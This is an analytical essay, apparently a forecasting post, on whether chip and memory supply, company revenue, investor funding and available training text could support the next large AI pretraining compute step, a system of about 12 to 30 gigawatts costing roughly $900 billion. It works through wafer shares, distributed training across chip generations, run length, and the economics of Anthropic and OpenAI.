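### The share of output one system would take

Each compute step costs about six times as much as the one before. If the cost per gigawatt stays about the same, that buys six times the power, and faster chips supply the rest of the increase in compute, a factor of about two. Nesov has given both 2 and 5 gigawatts as sizes for systems around 2028–2030, so the next step would be to 12 or 30 gigawatts.

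The table uses Patel's estimate of the wafers needed for a gigawatt of Rubin chips. The N3 figures are based on an assumed output of 175,000 wafers a month, or 2.1 million a year. The last two rows use 200 and 100 gigawatts a year. The higher figure is the ceiling Patel derived for 2030 from the number of EUV tools.

| | 12 GW system | 30 GW system |
|---|---|---|
| N3 wafers | 660,000 | 1.65 million |
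| Share of one year's N3 output | 31% | 79% |
| Share of two years' N3 output | 16% | 39% |
| DRAM wafers | 2.0 million | 5.1 million |
| Share of one year's AI chips at 100 GW a year | 12% | 30% |
| Share of one year's AI chips at 200 GW a year | 6% | 15% |

TSMC's current fabs could thus make the logic chips for either system within two years. If phone and PC chips still get as many wafers as they do now, a 12-gigawatt system would use about 26% of the N3 wafers that go to AI chips over two years at the current rate, and a 30-gigawatt system would use about 65%.

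The smaller system would need almost as many DRAM wafers as all the N3 wafers that TSMC makes in a year. The 20 gigawatts that Patel expects American data centres to add in 2026 would take 3.4 million DRAM wafers if they all used Rubin, and a 30-gigawatt system would need one and a half times as many. A company can't stockpile the memory over many years, because each generation of chips uses a newer type. Nesov expects HBM4 in Rubin, HBM4E in Rubin Ultra and HBM5 in the later Feynman systems. But Nvidia can reserve production, and Patel says it is negotiating three-year deals with the memory makers.

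No company gets the whole output, and none puts all its chips into one training run. A more realistic limit is

largest system = yearly output × years in the window × company's share × fraction used for the run

AI's present share of N3 wafers is enough to make about 23 gigawatts of chips a year. Suppose a company gets a quarter of two years' production, the same share OpenAI gets of Blackwell, and uses 30% of its chips for pretraining, about the fraction Nesov assumes. Its largest system would be 23 × 2 × 0.25 × 0.3 = 3.4 gigawatts, close to Nesov's figure of 3 gigawatts for a 2028 model. A company that divides its purchases between several designs, as Anthropic does with TPUs and Amazon's Trainium, would have less of each.

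With the same shares, a 12-gigawatt system would require world output of 80 gigawatts a year, about three and a half times what AI's share of N3 now allows. A 30-gigawatt system would require 200 gigawatts a year, which equals Patel's ceiling.

However, a company with a trillion dollars of revenue could outbid its rivals. If it bought half of all AI chips and used half of its purchases for one run, a 12-gigawatt system would need world output of 24 gigawatts a year, about the present level. Supply wouldn't delay that system if one company could buy that much of the market and was willing to serve fewer customers during the run. A 30-gigawatt system would need 60 gigawatts a year, so output would have to more than double first.

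### How much delay the single generation adds

Some of the wait would exist without any single-generation requirement, because chipmakers need time to build fabs. To see what the requirement itself adds, compare a company that can use all the chips it bought in the last five years with one that can use only those from the last two. If purchases grow by a factor *g* each year, then

chips from five years ÷ chips from two years = (1 − g⁻⁵) ÷ (1 − g⁻²)

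The company with the two-year window has to wait until its purchases have grown by this ratio. The delay in years is the logarithm of the ratio divided by the logarithm of *g*.

| Growth in purchases per year | Five years' chips compared with two years' | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2-fold | 1.96 | 3.7 years |
| 1.55-fold | 1.52 | 1 year |
| 2.5-fold | 1.18 | 2 months |

The middle row is close to the growth in AI revenue that TSMC forecast in January 2026. The last row uses the recent growth in the total computing power of AI chips sold, so faster chips count for more. The slow rate is only an illustration of a market that has cooled.

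The delay is short in a fast-growing market because most chips are new. Old chips would add little even if mixing them with new ones had no drawbacks. Nesov's figures lead to a similar result. He expects an AI company to have 40 gigawatts of chips at the end of 2030, including 23 bought in the previous two years, when Feynman is the newest generation. Up to 13 of the remaining 17 gigawatts would be Rubin. By his estimates of speed, all 40 gigawatts would perform only about 1.5 times as many FP8 operations as the Feynman chips alone, which is far less than a compute step.

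The single-generation requirement hardly affects the systems in his series either. He gives the 2030 model 7 of the company's 28 gigawatts and the 2031 model 11 of 40. Without the requirement, and at the 30% share he uses for the 2028 model, they would get 8.4 and 12 gigawatts.

The need for chips of one generation would matter more in a market that had stopped growing, and Nesov expects a slowdown before the next large step. If chip purchases level off around 2030 and a trillion-dollar company appears a few years later, old chips will make up much of the world's supply, and being unable to combine them could add a delay of several years. Bad timing could lengthen that delay. A company that got its money just after a generation had sold out might wait up to two years for the next launch, then another year or two for most of the chips.

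Long lead times alone can also delay the date to the mid-2030s. Epoch AI estimates that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year between planning and use. Its starting trend would give a company a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but the growing lead times move that to about 2035. This estimate covers all of a company's compute, so it doesn't depend on which chips can train together.

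### Training with rare synchronisation

Google DeepMind has developed methods that let groups of chips work mostly alone. In DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication), each group is called a learner and has its own copy of the model. A learner trains on its own data for *H* steps, then reports how far its parameters have moved. The system averages these movements over all *M* learners:

average change = (1 ÷ M) × sum of (old parameters − learner's new parameters)

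It then updates the shared model with this average, as if it were the proposed change from an ordinary training step. Because the learners exchange results only once every *H* steps, they send much less data. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, sends the model in pieces at different times to avoid peaks in traffic. But in both versions, fast learners still have to wait for slow ones.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) removes most of that waiting. A central program updates the shared model as soon as a minimum number of learners have reported, and it waits a little longer for the others only if this won't hold up training. It gives each learner a weight:

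weight = tokens processed × (tokens processed ÷ steps taken)

If two learners process the same number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model reads) per step and one is 3.5 times as fast, it takes 3.5 times as many steps and gets 3.5 times the weight. The slow learner still contributes in proportion to the data it processes, without delaying the fast one.

The method is mainly meant to keep training going when chips fail. If each chip fails once a year on average, a system with 2.4 million chips has a failure about every 13 seconds. In simulations of such a system, ordinary training spent only 40% of its capacity on useful work, even when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure. With 16 learners, the figure was 86%, because a failure interrupts only one learner. These simulations assumed that all chips ran at the same speed, so they don't test mixed chip generations.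 The actual training runs used only thousands of chips.

Douillard reports that his team trained a model on two generations of Google's chips, TPU v6e and TPU v5p, in one run, and that the model performed as well as one trained on a single type. This is the most direct evidence that a training run doesn't strictly need chips of one generation, though he doesn't say in the post how much time the extra chips saved.

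The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over connections of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, which ordinary links between data centres can provide. Training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation over similar distances. In a simulation with eight data centres, the new method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, average accuracy on a set of benchmarks was only slightly lower than with conventional training, at 64.1% compared with 64.4%.

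Training across sites allows a company to build a 12-gigawatt system from six 2-gigawatt sites, so no single place has to supply all the power. But if every site uses Feynman chips, the company still has to buy 12 gigawatts of them from one production window. It can count the Rubin chips it already owns toward the 12 gigawatts only if the system mixes generations.

The largest uncertainty is whether the method works for much larger models. Nesov's 2028 model would be 20,000 times as large as the 12-billion-parameter model, and a small loss of quality could grow with size. Each learner must also hold the whole model, so a group of old chips has to be very large to take part, though a company with gigawatts of older hardware should be able to manage that. Douillard writes that new hardware doesn't arrive everywhere at once and that training across generations could ease the resulting shortages,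 so Google DeepMind has a practical reason to keep developing the method. If it works for the largest models, it could remove most of the delay in the table above, but a company would still need new fabs for most of a compute step.

### Longer runs

A company can also get more training compute from the same chips by using them for longer. Nesov assumes three months of pretraining. A nine-month run would need a third as many chips for the same number of operations.

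The drawback is that a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and training methods. Suppose a company wants a finished model by a certain date, and chips and methods together become *g* times as effective each year. The value of a run that lasts *d* years is then proportional to

d × g⁻ᵈ

which is highest when d = 1 ÷ ln *g*. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms multiply the effect of compute by 3 each year and that hardware price-performance grows 1.35-fold. Together these give g = 4.05, so the best length is 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months. After that, each additional month adds less than the company loses by starting a month earlier. Epoch AI's 90% interval is wide, from 6.1 to 14.2 months, mainly because algorithmic progress is hard to measure.

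Extending a run from 3 to 8.6 months multiplies its operations by 2.9. A 30-gigawatt step would then need only about 10.5 gigawatts of the same chips, and a 12-gigawatt step about 4.2. But the run's value rises only about 1.5-fold by the formula, because the rest of the gain offsets the earlier start. The longer run also keeps the chips from other work for nearly six more months.

Companies may reach the limit on useful training length before the next step. If training runs keep getting longer at the same rate, Epoch AI expects them to reach that limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029. The systems of 2028–2030 would then already train for eight or nine months, and the step after them couldn't gain much from longer runs. The limit would rise to 13 months if progress were slower, with algorithms improving only twofold a year and hardware 1.25-fold, the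 low ends of Epoch AI's ranges.

Epoch AI also thinks that companies can add new chips during a run, with some engineering effort. Because a new generation arrives gradually, a company could start training when a fifth of the system was ready and add racks as they came. If the system grew steadily to full size over 8.6 months, it would do 60% of the operations that a full-size system would do in that time, without using any older chips.

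## How much revenue would pay for the next step?

Nesov doesn't show how he arrived at a trillion dollars a year, but the figures in earlier sections give a similar amount. He assigns 3 gigawatts to pretraining a 2028 model. A gigawatt of data centre costs about $50 billion, so that system costs about $150 billion. A compute step multiplies the cost by about six, so the next system would cost about $900 billion. At the same price per gigawatt, it would draw 18 gigawatts, which is between the 12 and 30 gigawatts given in the last section.

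The company doesn't need $900 billion in a single year, because the hardware works for several years:

revenue needed per year = cost of the system ÷ (years of use × share of revenue spent on the system)

Spread over four to five years, the system costs $180–225 billion a year. A company that can spend 20–25% of its revenue on it needs annual revenue of $720 billion to $1.1 trillion.

AI companies often rent their hardware, so rents offer a check. In March 2026, Patel put the yearly rent at roughly $10 billion per gigawatt, and his interviewer put it at $10–13 billion. At those rates, eighteen gigawatts would cost $180–234 billion a year. The match is weaker evidence than it seems, because $10 billion is just $50 billion spread over five years, with nothing left for electricity, interest or the owner's profit. An owner who borrowed $900 billion at 8% and repaid it in five equal yearly instalments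 would pay $225 billion a year, not $180 billion.

Nesov wrote in another comment that a 5-gigawatt training system costs at least $50 billion a year, and that its owner would spend $100 billion in total if half of the owner's compute went to serving customers. Multiplying the 5 gigawatts and the $100 billion by ten gives 50 gigawatts and $1 trillion, and 50 gigawatts is the top of the range he has linked to a trillion dollars of revenue. He may therefore have picked a trillion because it is the next power of ten, rather than working out the revenue needed for one compute step.

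By this rule, the owner of an 18-gigawatt system would spend $360 billion a year on compute. It would need more revenue than that to pay its staff and sales partners too. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on compute in the first half of 2026. At that ratio, $360 billion of compute would require about $655 billion of revenue.

### What share of revenue can one system take?

The best evidence on this share is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before a planned public share sale. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $16.29 billion and spent $8.95 billion on compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, $2.38 billion of the compute spending went to serving paying customers, and at least $5.93 billion, or 36% of revenue, went to training, research and internal use. The $5.93 billion figure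 is an estimate because Anthropic treats its compute as one shared pool.

That 36% also pays for experiments, smaller models and Anthropic's own use of Claude. Nesov assumes that about 30% of a company's compute goes into pretraining its largest model. With compute at 55% of revenue, this gives

30% × 55% = 16.5% of revenue

$180 billion ÷ 0.165 = $1.09 trillion

The 55% may not last. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* reports that Anthropic's compute cost 201% of its revenue in the first half of 2025. Investors covered the difference. At that ratio, one system could take 60% of revenue, and revenue of $300 billion a year would be enough. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on compute, so compute took only 48% of revenue and the revenue needed would be $1.25 trillion a year. But Anthropic says its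 customers have consistently wanted more compute than it had. With more supply, it would probably spend a larger share of its revenue on compute, which would lower the revenue needed again.

The table starts from a $900 billion system, five years of use and a 20% share, which together require $900 billion of revenue a year. Each row changes one assumption. The shares and sizes come from the figures above, and the other alternatives are illustrative.

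| Assumption | Starting value | Cheaper case | Revenue needed | Dearer case | Revenue needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue spent on the system | 20% | 60% | $300 billion | 14.4% | $1.25 trillion |
| Size of the system | 18 GW | 12 GW | $600 billion | 30 GW | $1.5 trillion |
| Years of use | 5 | 7 | $640 billion | 3 | $1.5 trillion |
| Chip seller's margin, as a share of total cost | 25% | none | $675 billion | 40% | $1.13 trillion |
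| Cost per gigawatt | $50 billion | $40 billion | $720 billion | $60 billion | $1.08 trillion |

The share of revenue spent on compute matters most, because investors' money can raise it far above what a profitable company would spend. How long the chips stay useful matters much more than Nvidia's margin, which took up much of the debate in the comments on Nesov's 2025 post.

People disagree sharply about how long AI chips last. The investor Michael Burry has argued that they last three years or less. Patel explains the reasoning with the H100, which rented for about $2 an hour in 2024. Nvidia triples or quadruples performance every two years and raises the price by much less, so on that basis an H100 would rent for $1 an hour in 2026 and $0.70 in 2027. But AI companies were paying up to $2.40 in early 2026. Patel says this is because nobody can get enough of the new chips, so the price of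 an old chip depends on the revenue it can generate, which is higher when it runs a better model.

A chip shortage therefore makes hardware last longer, which lowers the yearly cost of a system. If chipmakers caught up with demand, old chips would lose value faster and Burry's figure would become more realistic. Chips and other short-lived equipment are also only part of the cost, making up about 75% of Microsoft's capital spending in the third quarter of 2026. If the other 25% of a $900 billion system lasted 15 years, a three-year chip life would require $1.2 trillion of revenue instead of $1.5 trillion.

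A trillion dollars is thus a reasonable round estimate of the revenue needed by a company that covers its costs from revenue and uses just under a third of its compute for one model. A company with half that revenue could still take the step if it concentrated its compute on one model or had investors who accepted large losses.

### Revenue at the end of 2026

On 29 September, Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (Mills, 2026, *Scoop*). Within ten days, AI stocks fell on a report that the true number was much lower (Wheatley, 2026, *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower*). OpenAI had told investors in September that its run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion.

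It was still $50 billion at the end of November, about 20% below the company's internal target for the quarter, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Business Standard's *OpenAI misses revenue target, triggering global AI stock selloff*. The Journal report attributes much of the stall to a weak debut for the GPT-6.2 model.

| Third quarter of 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
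| Revenue | $10 billion | $16.96 billion |
| The same, times four | $40 billion | $68 billion |
| Growth over the previous quarter | nearly 50% | 47% |
| Operating loss | $10.9 billion | $0.57 billion |

The OpenAI figures come from people who described an investor call to reporters, and no auditor has publicly confirmed them. Anthropic published its own numbers. A filing of this kind must contain audited accounts for past full years, but its 2026 figures would normally be unaudited.

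The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for Claude through cloud partners such as Amazon, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to *OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал* (2026). Tom's Hardware's breakdown shows that partner fees and marketing together took 19% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's $68 billion to no less than about $55 billion.

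Together the two companies earn roughly $118 billion a year at these rates. Nesov's condition is about a single company, so a trillion dollars of annual revenue split evenly among four companies wouldn't meet it. If each put 16.5% of its $250 billion into its largest system, it could spend $41 billion a year on that system, enough for about 4 gigawatts.

Revenue totals for the whole industry can count the same money several times. When a customer pays Anthropic, the payment is revenue for Anthropic, part of it becomes revenue for Amazon's cloud business, and part of that becomes revenue for a chip designer and then for TSMC.

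### How long would growth to a trillion take?

OpenAI's revenue would have to grow 20-fold from $50 billion, and Anthropic's nearly 15-fold from $68 billion. The time this takes is

years = ln(growth needed) ÷ ln(growth per year)

| Growth per year | OpenAI, from the end of November 2026 | Anthropic, from the middle of the third quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 7.4 years, to 2034 | 6.6 years, to 2033 |
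| 2-fold | 4.3 years, to spring 2031 | 3.9 years, to mid-2030 |
| 3-fold | 2.7 years, to the second half of 2029 | 2.4 years, to early 2029 |

These dates mark when the run rate reaches $1 trillion, and revenue booked over a full year would reach it about six months later in every row. Starting from the mistaken $70 billion figure would have shortened OpenAI's path by half a year if revenue doubles each year and by about four months if it triples, so the date depends far less on the starting point than on the growth rate.

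Tripling is plausible, since OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter was nearly three times that of a year earlier. Anthropic's revenue has grown much faster, from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.59 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*. It took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If Anthropic kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would reach a run rate of $1 trillion in the second quarter of 2028.

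Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. If the growth rate kept falling by the same proportion each quarter, to 15% and then 5%, the run rate would level off near $84 billion. Two quarters of data are too few to tell whether the run rate will reach $1 trillion in less than two years or never reach it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks growth probably picked up again in the fourth quarter. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors that its growth rate could decline.

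### Where would a trillion dollars come from?

Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft and SpaceX had combined revenue of $645 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $2.6 trillion a year (LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*). To pay for the next step, one AI company would need revenue equal to nearly 40% of that annual total.

Subscriptions at today's prices can't bring in enough revenue to pay for the next step. OpenAI has told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). Even if every weekly user paid $20 a month, the total would be about $280 billion a year. Advertising on ChatGPT brings in about $3 billion a year so far.

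Most of the money would have to come from businesses, and Anthropic's filing offers some support for that. By September 2026, customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 and over 30% of the world's 2,000 largest companies had each spent at least $100,000 with Anthropic over the previous 12 months. Because so many large companies are already customers, further growth has to come mainly from customers spending more. About 250 customers spend at least $10 million a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. If the 2,000 largest companies supplied the whole trillion, they would pay an average of $500 million each.

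Companies pay sums like that for labour, but not usually for software. At $100,000 per worker, a trillion dollars would pay 10 million people for a year. The interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, argued that an H100 running something as capable as a human office worker would earn back its price within a couple of months. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects what he calls a data centre of geniuses within about two to five years, which ought to earn trillions. Dwarkesh Patel found this forecast hard to reconcile with Amodei's caution about buying compute.

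Today's models are far from earning that much. Dylan Patel estimated in March that the world could eventually spend at most somewhat over $100 billion a year, probably, on the output of GPT-5.4, then a leading model. His guess for GPT-4 was between a few billion dollars and a few tens of billions. One or two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 would bring the market to $1 trillion a year if each enlarged it by the same factor. However, several companies would share that market, and customers take time to adopt each new model.

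Competition also pushes prices down. Anthropic says that Opus 5.5, released in September, cut the cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5. After a cut of that size, Anthropic would have to sell about 1.7 times as much work to keep revenue level, and about 25 times as much to increase it 15-fold. Cheaper models attract new uses, and Anthropic says it made the cuts without reducing its margins. But as Patel points out, AI companies can't keep all the value their models create while rivals sell something similar.

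The prices investors were willing to pay in late 2026 imply high revenue growth, but probably not annual revenue of a trillion dollars soon. In November, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, about 20 times its annualised revenue. If buyers want a return of 10% a year for five years, the company would have to be worth $2.25 trillion in 2031. If they expect a more mature company to be worth five times its revenue, it would then need revenue of $450 billion. The result depends heavily on the assumed multiple, and with a multiple of two or three, the same price would fit revenue of about a trillion dollars.

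### Can investors pay before the revenue arrives?

By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, and its operations brought in cash in the first half of 2026. OpenAI says it has more than $130 billion on its balance sheet (NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check*). The next system would cost $180 billion a year, so either company could pay for about nine months of it. At their third-quarter rate, OpenAI's operating losses would use up $130 billion in three years, even without such a system.

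AI companies don't have to raise the full price of the hardware, because they can commit to renting it. Patel says that the vast majority of OpenAI's compute is on five-year contracts. But the cloud company that builds the system has to believe that the AI company will pay. Patel says suppliers refused to sign new deals with OpenAI for about four months because it didn't have the money, and came back once it had raised more. So an AI company can get hardware before it has the revenue to pay for it, at least for a while, if lenders are confident that it will pay.

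Anthropic has already promised to spend far more than it earns. The New York Times counts up to $807 billion in agreements over the coming decade, some of them conditional, while Daily Sabah reports more than $500 billion with six partners. Tom's Hardware calculates that the five largest agreements would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered. At $10–13 billion per gigawatt, that would rent 8–10 gigawatts, which is about what Nesov expects a leading company to control at the end of 2027 and roughly the level from which the next step would start. To keep compute at 55% of revenue, Anthropic would need to earn about $190 billion a year, nearly three times its present rate.

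Spending further ahead of revenue risks bankruptcy. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months before needing it. Suppose a company expects its revenue to triple each year and orders compute that will cost 55% of the revenue it expects in 18 months. If revenue only doubles each year, the compute will cost all of its revenue. Amodei has given this risk as his reason for buying cautiously, and Patel thinks that caution left Anthropic short of compute in 2026.

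Large cloud companies can take more risk because their other businesses support them. Fitzgerald (2026) calculates in *Follow the CAPEX* that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent over $210 billion on capital projects in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion in the full year. A $900 billion system built over two years would cost $450 billion a year, more than 60% of the four companies' combined spending for 2026. Alphabet, Google's parent, expects to spend over $300 billion in 2027. That could buy 6 gigawatts, but the company also needs hardware for its own products and its cloud customers.

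Some of these companies also finance the customers who rent from them. Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, with up to $20 billion more to come, and Google has committed up to $40 billion. Anthropic spends part of that money on their cloud services. Such deals can get a training system built sooner, but they aren't evidence that customers will pay for what it produces. They also concentrate risk, because a fall in Anthropic's sales would hurt Amazon and Google both as shareholders and as suppliers.

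SpaceX's plan fits worst with Nesov's premise. The company intends to invest $278 billion in 2027 in its Colossus data centres in Tennessee, according to Finance.ua's *Техногіганти втратили $900 млрд капіталізації через ШІ*, which relays the Financial Times. At $50 billion per gigawatt, that would pay for about 5.6 gigawatts in one year, nearly twice the capacity of the $150 billion system in the calculation above. If SpaceX carries out the plan and uses much of the hardware for one model, it will have far exceeded what Nesov thought investors would fund without matching revenue, though it would still be less than a third of the way to $900 billion.

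Investors were already uneasy about such plans by late 2026. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had free cash flow (the cash left after capital spending) of about −$45 billion in the third quarter, compared with +$36 billion a year earlier. The four large cloud companies lost about $900 billion in market value after reporting their results. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that, to pay for more building, Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling shares and Meta is considering $95 billion. OpenAI cut its fundraising target from at least $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion.

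According to the same editorial, however, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Google says it can't meet the demand for its data centres. Bank of America expects the large cloud companies to spend $1.16 trillion in 2027, about $163 billion more than their businesses bring in, according to LaC News24. If lenders and shareholders cover that gap, spending will keep growing ahead of AI revenue for at least another year.

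This evidence supports a weaker version of Nesov's premise. Investors will pay for systems well before the revenue exists, and in larger sums than seemed plausible in 2025. But investors react quickly when growth disappoints, and they would have to stay patient for several years to fund an 18-gigawatt system. Outside money seems more likely to lower the revenue threshold to several hundred billion dollars than to remove it.

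### If the money arrives before the fabs

Late supply is already holding up some planned spending. Microsoft planned to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion because outside providers delivered computing capacity late (聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*). Such delays can come from unfinished buildings as well as missing chips, so they don't prove a shortage of wafers.

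The gap would be much wider for a company whose revenue grew quickly to $1 trillion. Growing from $190 billion to $1 trillion takes about 18 months if revenue triples each year, two and a half years if it doubles, and four years if it grows 1.5-fold. A new fab takes three to five years to reach full output, so if revenue doubled or tripled each year, chipmakers would have to start building before it reached $190 billion. If it grew 1.5-fold each year, they could start at $190 billion and still have much of the new capacity ready in time.

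A company that had the money too early would first bid up prices. If the cost of a gigawatt rose from $50 billion to $75 billion, $900 billion would buy 12 gigawatts instead of 18. Much of the increase would go to Nvidia, the memory makers and the owners of existing data centres. The company could also outbid its competitors for chips, but that would not increase the world's supply. Old hardware would become more valuable, and any AI company that had signed long contracts at earlier prices would have a large cost advantage.

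Future chip capacity would be the most useful thing to buy at that point. A company with hundreds of billions of dollars could pay chipmakers in advance or agree to buy their output for many years. TSMC builds late because it fears empty fabs, and such a deal would remove that fear. The company still couldn't make construction much faster.

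## Would the next step be spent on pretraining?

Nesov's forecast is about pretraining, but an AI company with enough money and hardware for the next compute step could instead use that hardware to serve customers or to run reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. It would have a good reason to do so if it didn't have enough text for a larger pretraining run.

### How much text a larger run needs

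Most recent large models are mixture-of-experts models. Part of each layer consists of many separate blocks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. The parameters that process a given token are the active parameters, and they determine the amount of calculation:

training compute = 6 × active parameters × tokens

With a fixed amount of compute, a company can train a larger model on fewer tokens or a smaller one on more. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (Abnar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) found that the best choice depends on sparsity, the fraction of a model's parameters that are inactive. Sparser models should have fewer active parameters and train on more tokens. They also predict text better for the same compute, which explains their popularity.

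In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov starts from the 40 tokens per parameter that Meta found best for Llama 3, a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token). From Abnar and colleagues' measurements, he estimates that a model needs three times as many tokens per active parameter if one parameter in eight is active, and six times as many if one in 32 is. The second case gives 240 tokens per active parameter. For *N* active parameters and his 2028 run of 2e28 FLOP,

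6 × N × 240N = 2e28, so N ≈ 3.7 trillion and 240N ≈ 900 trillion tokens

Both numbers grow with the square root of compute. A run 12.6 times larger, which is two years of growth at the old pace, would need 3.55 times as many tokens.

| Type of model | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens for 2e28 FLOP | Tokens for 2.5e29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 40 | 370 trillion | 1,300 trillion |
| One parameter in 8 active | 120 | 630 trillion | 2,200 trillion |
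| One parameter in 32 active | 240 | 900 trillion | 3,200 trillion |

Known datasets are far smaller. Qwen 3 and Llama 4 Scout, both from 2025, trained on 36 and 40 trillion tokens. *Motif 3* (2026) used about 12.5 trillion, including text collected as late as March 2026. Nesov cites an estimate of 240 trillion tokens for all of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, before any filtering. *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity* (Jha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives 280 trillion for a raw web collection of this kind, of which only 2.4%, about 7 trillion, passed a strict quality filter. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) puts the growth in the supply of web text at only about 3% a year.

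The figure of 240 is an extrapolation and could be too low or too high. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (2025), accuracy on reasoning problems peaked at about 20 tokens per *total* parameter. With one parameter in 32 active, that is 640 tokens per active parameter, and the 2028 run would need nearly 1,500 trillion. But *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (Sarkar, Tang and Zha, 2026) found that very sparse models lose much of a real system's speed to moving data between chips. Its best model for a fixed set of chips and training time was less sparse than the best model by operation count alone, and a less sparse model would need fewer tokens. Even a dense model of 2028, though, would need nine times as many tokens as Llama 4 Scout, so the shortage doesn't depend on the exact ratio.

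### Repeating the text

The obvious remedy is to train on the same text several times. In 2023, Muennighoff and colleagues found that about five passes over a dataset were nearly as good as five times as much fresh text, and that up to 15 were still somewhat useful. They described the falling value of repetition with a formula:

value in fresh tokens = unique tokens × (1 + r × (1 − e^(−extra passes ÷ r)))

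The constant *r* sets how quickly repeated data loses value. However many times a company trains on a dataset, the dataset is never worth more than (1 + *r*) times its size in fresh data. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When Data Is Scarce*, measured *r* at 4.4 for dense models, so 40 trillion unique tokens could be worth at most about 216 trillion fresh ones. A run that needs the equivalent of 3,200 trillion fresh tokens would require about 590 trillion unique ones, more than twice either estimate of the raw web.

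Newer experiments suggest that this formula is too optimistic, because it assumes that repetition never does harm. In *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of models with up to a billion parameters. Each extra pass over the data did more damage than the one before, and the damage was greater in larger models. They recommend that, past a certain point, additional compute go to a larger model instead of more passes. In one test with 500 million unique tokens, a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for three passes had a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 17.7, compared with 20.4 for a model of 700 million trained for ten passes with the same compute.

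A company that is short of training text can therefore still benefit from more compute, but it has to build a bigger model, which costs more to serve.

Mixture-of-experts models lose more from repeated training data than dense models do. In Jha and colleagues' smallest models, dense versions could repeat their data eight times with little loss, while mixture-of-experts versions got worse after four passes and fell behind the dense ones at 32. The damage depended on total parameters, including inactive ones. This is a problem for Nesov's calculation, which combines very sparse models with 5 to 14 passes. Jha and colleagues prevented much of the damage by randomly switching off parts of the model during training or hiding some of its outputs. When these measures were strong enough, mixture-of-experts models again did better than dense ones, even after 64 passes, though never as well as with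 fresh text.

Kim and colleagues report the largest gain. They used only 200 million tokens but assumed unlimited compute. During training, they pulled the model's parameters towards zero up to 30 times as strongly as usual, which makes memorising harder. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. They estimate that the usual method would need 5.17 times as much data to match the result, even with the best number of passes over the data.

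If that gain held for a dataset 200,000 times larger and came on top of the value of repetition, 40 trillion tokens would be worth about 1,100 trillion. That would be enough for the 2028 model but only a third of what the next one needs. This estimate is generous because the full gain requires unlimited compute. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) also cites doubts about whether averaging several models is ever the best use of a limited compute budget.

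Companies can also relax their quality filters. Jha and colleagues got better results from one pass over unfiltered web text than from 32 passes over strictly filtered text. They expect a moderate filter and a few passes to work better than either. For a company that already stores most of the web, relaxing the filters is probably the cheapest way to get more tokens, though the model will learn less from each added token.

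### Synthetic text and video

Models can also write training text. *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026) notes that when good text on a subject is scarce, developers already use synthetic data instead of repeating what they have. One reader of Nesov's 2025 post warned that training on whatever a model writes makes the next model worse. A better method is to let the model think for a long time about each problem, keep only the good answers and train its successor on them. The reader thought this would most likely work in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

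Generating synthetic text also uses compute. Each token takes about a third of the compute needed to train a model of the same size on it, and more if the generating model reasons at length or discards most of its attempts. Nesov doubted that this would produce enough good text, and suggested that training on the filler needed for a trillion-dollar training system could be worse than making a 60th pass over the best text available.

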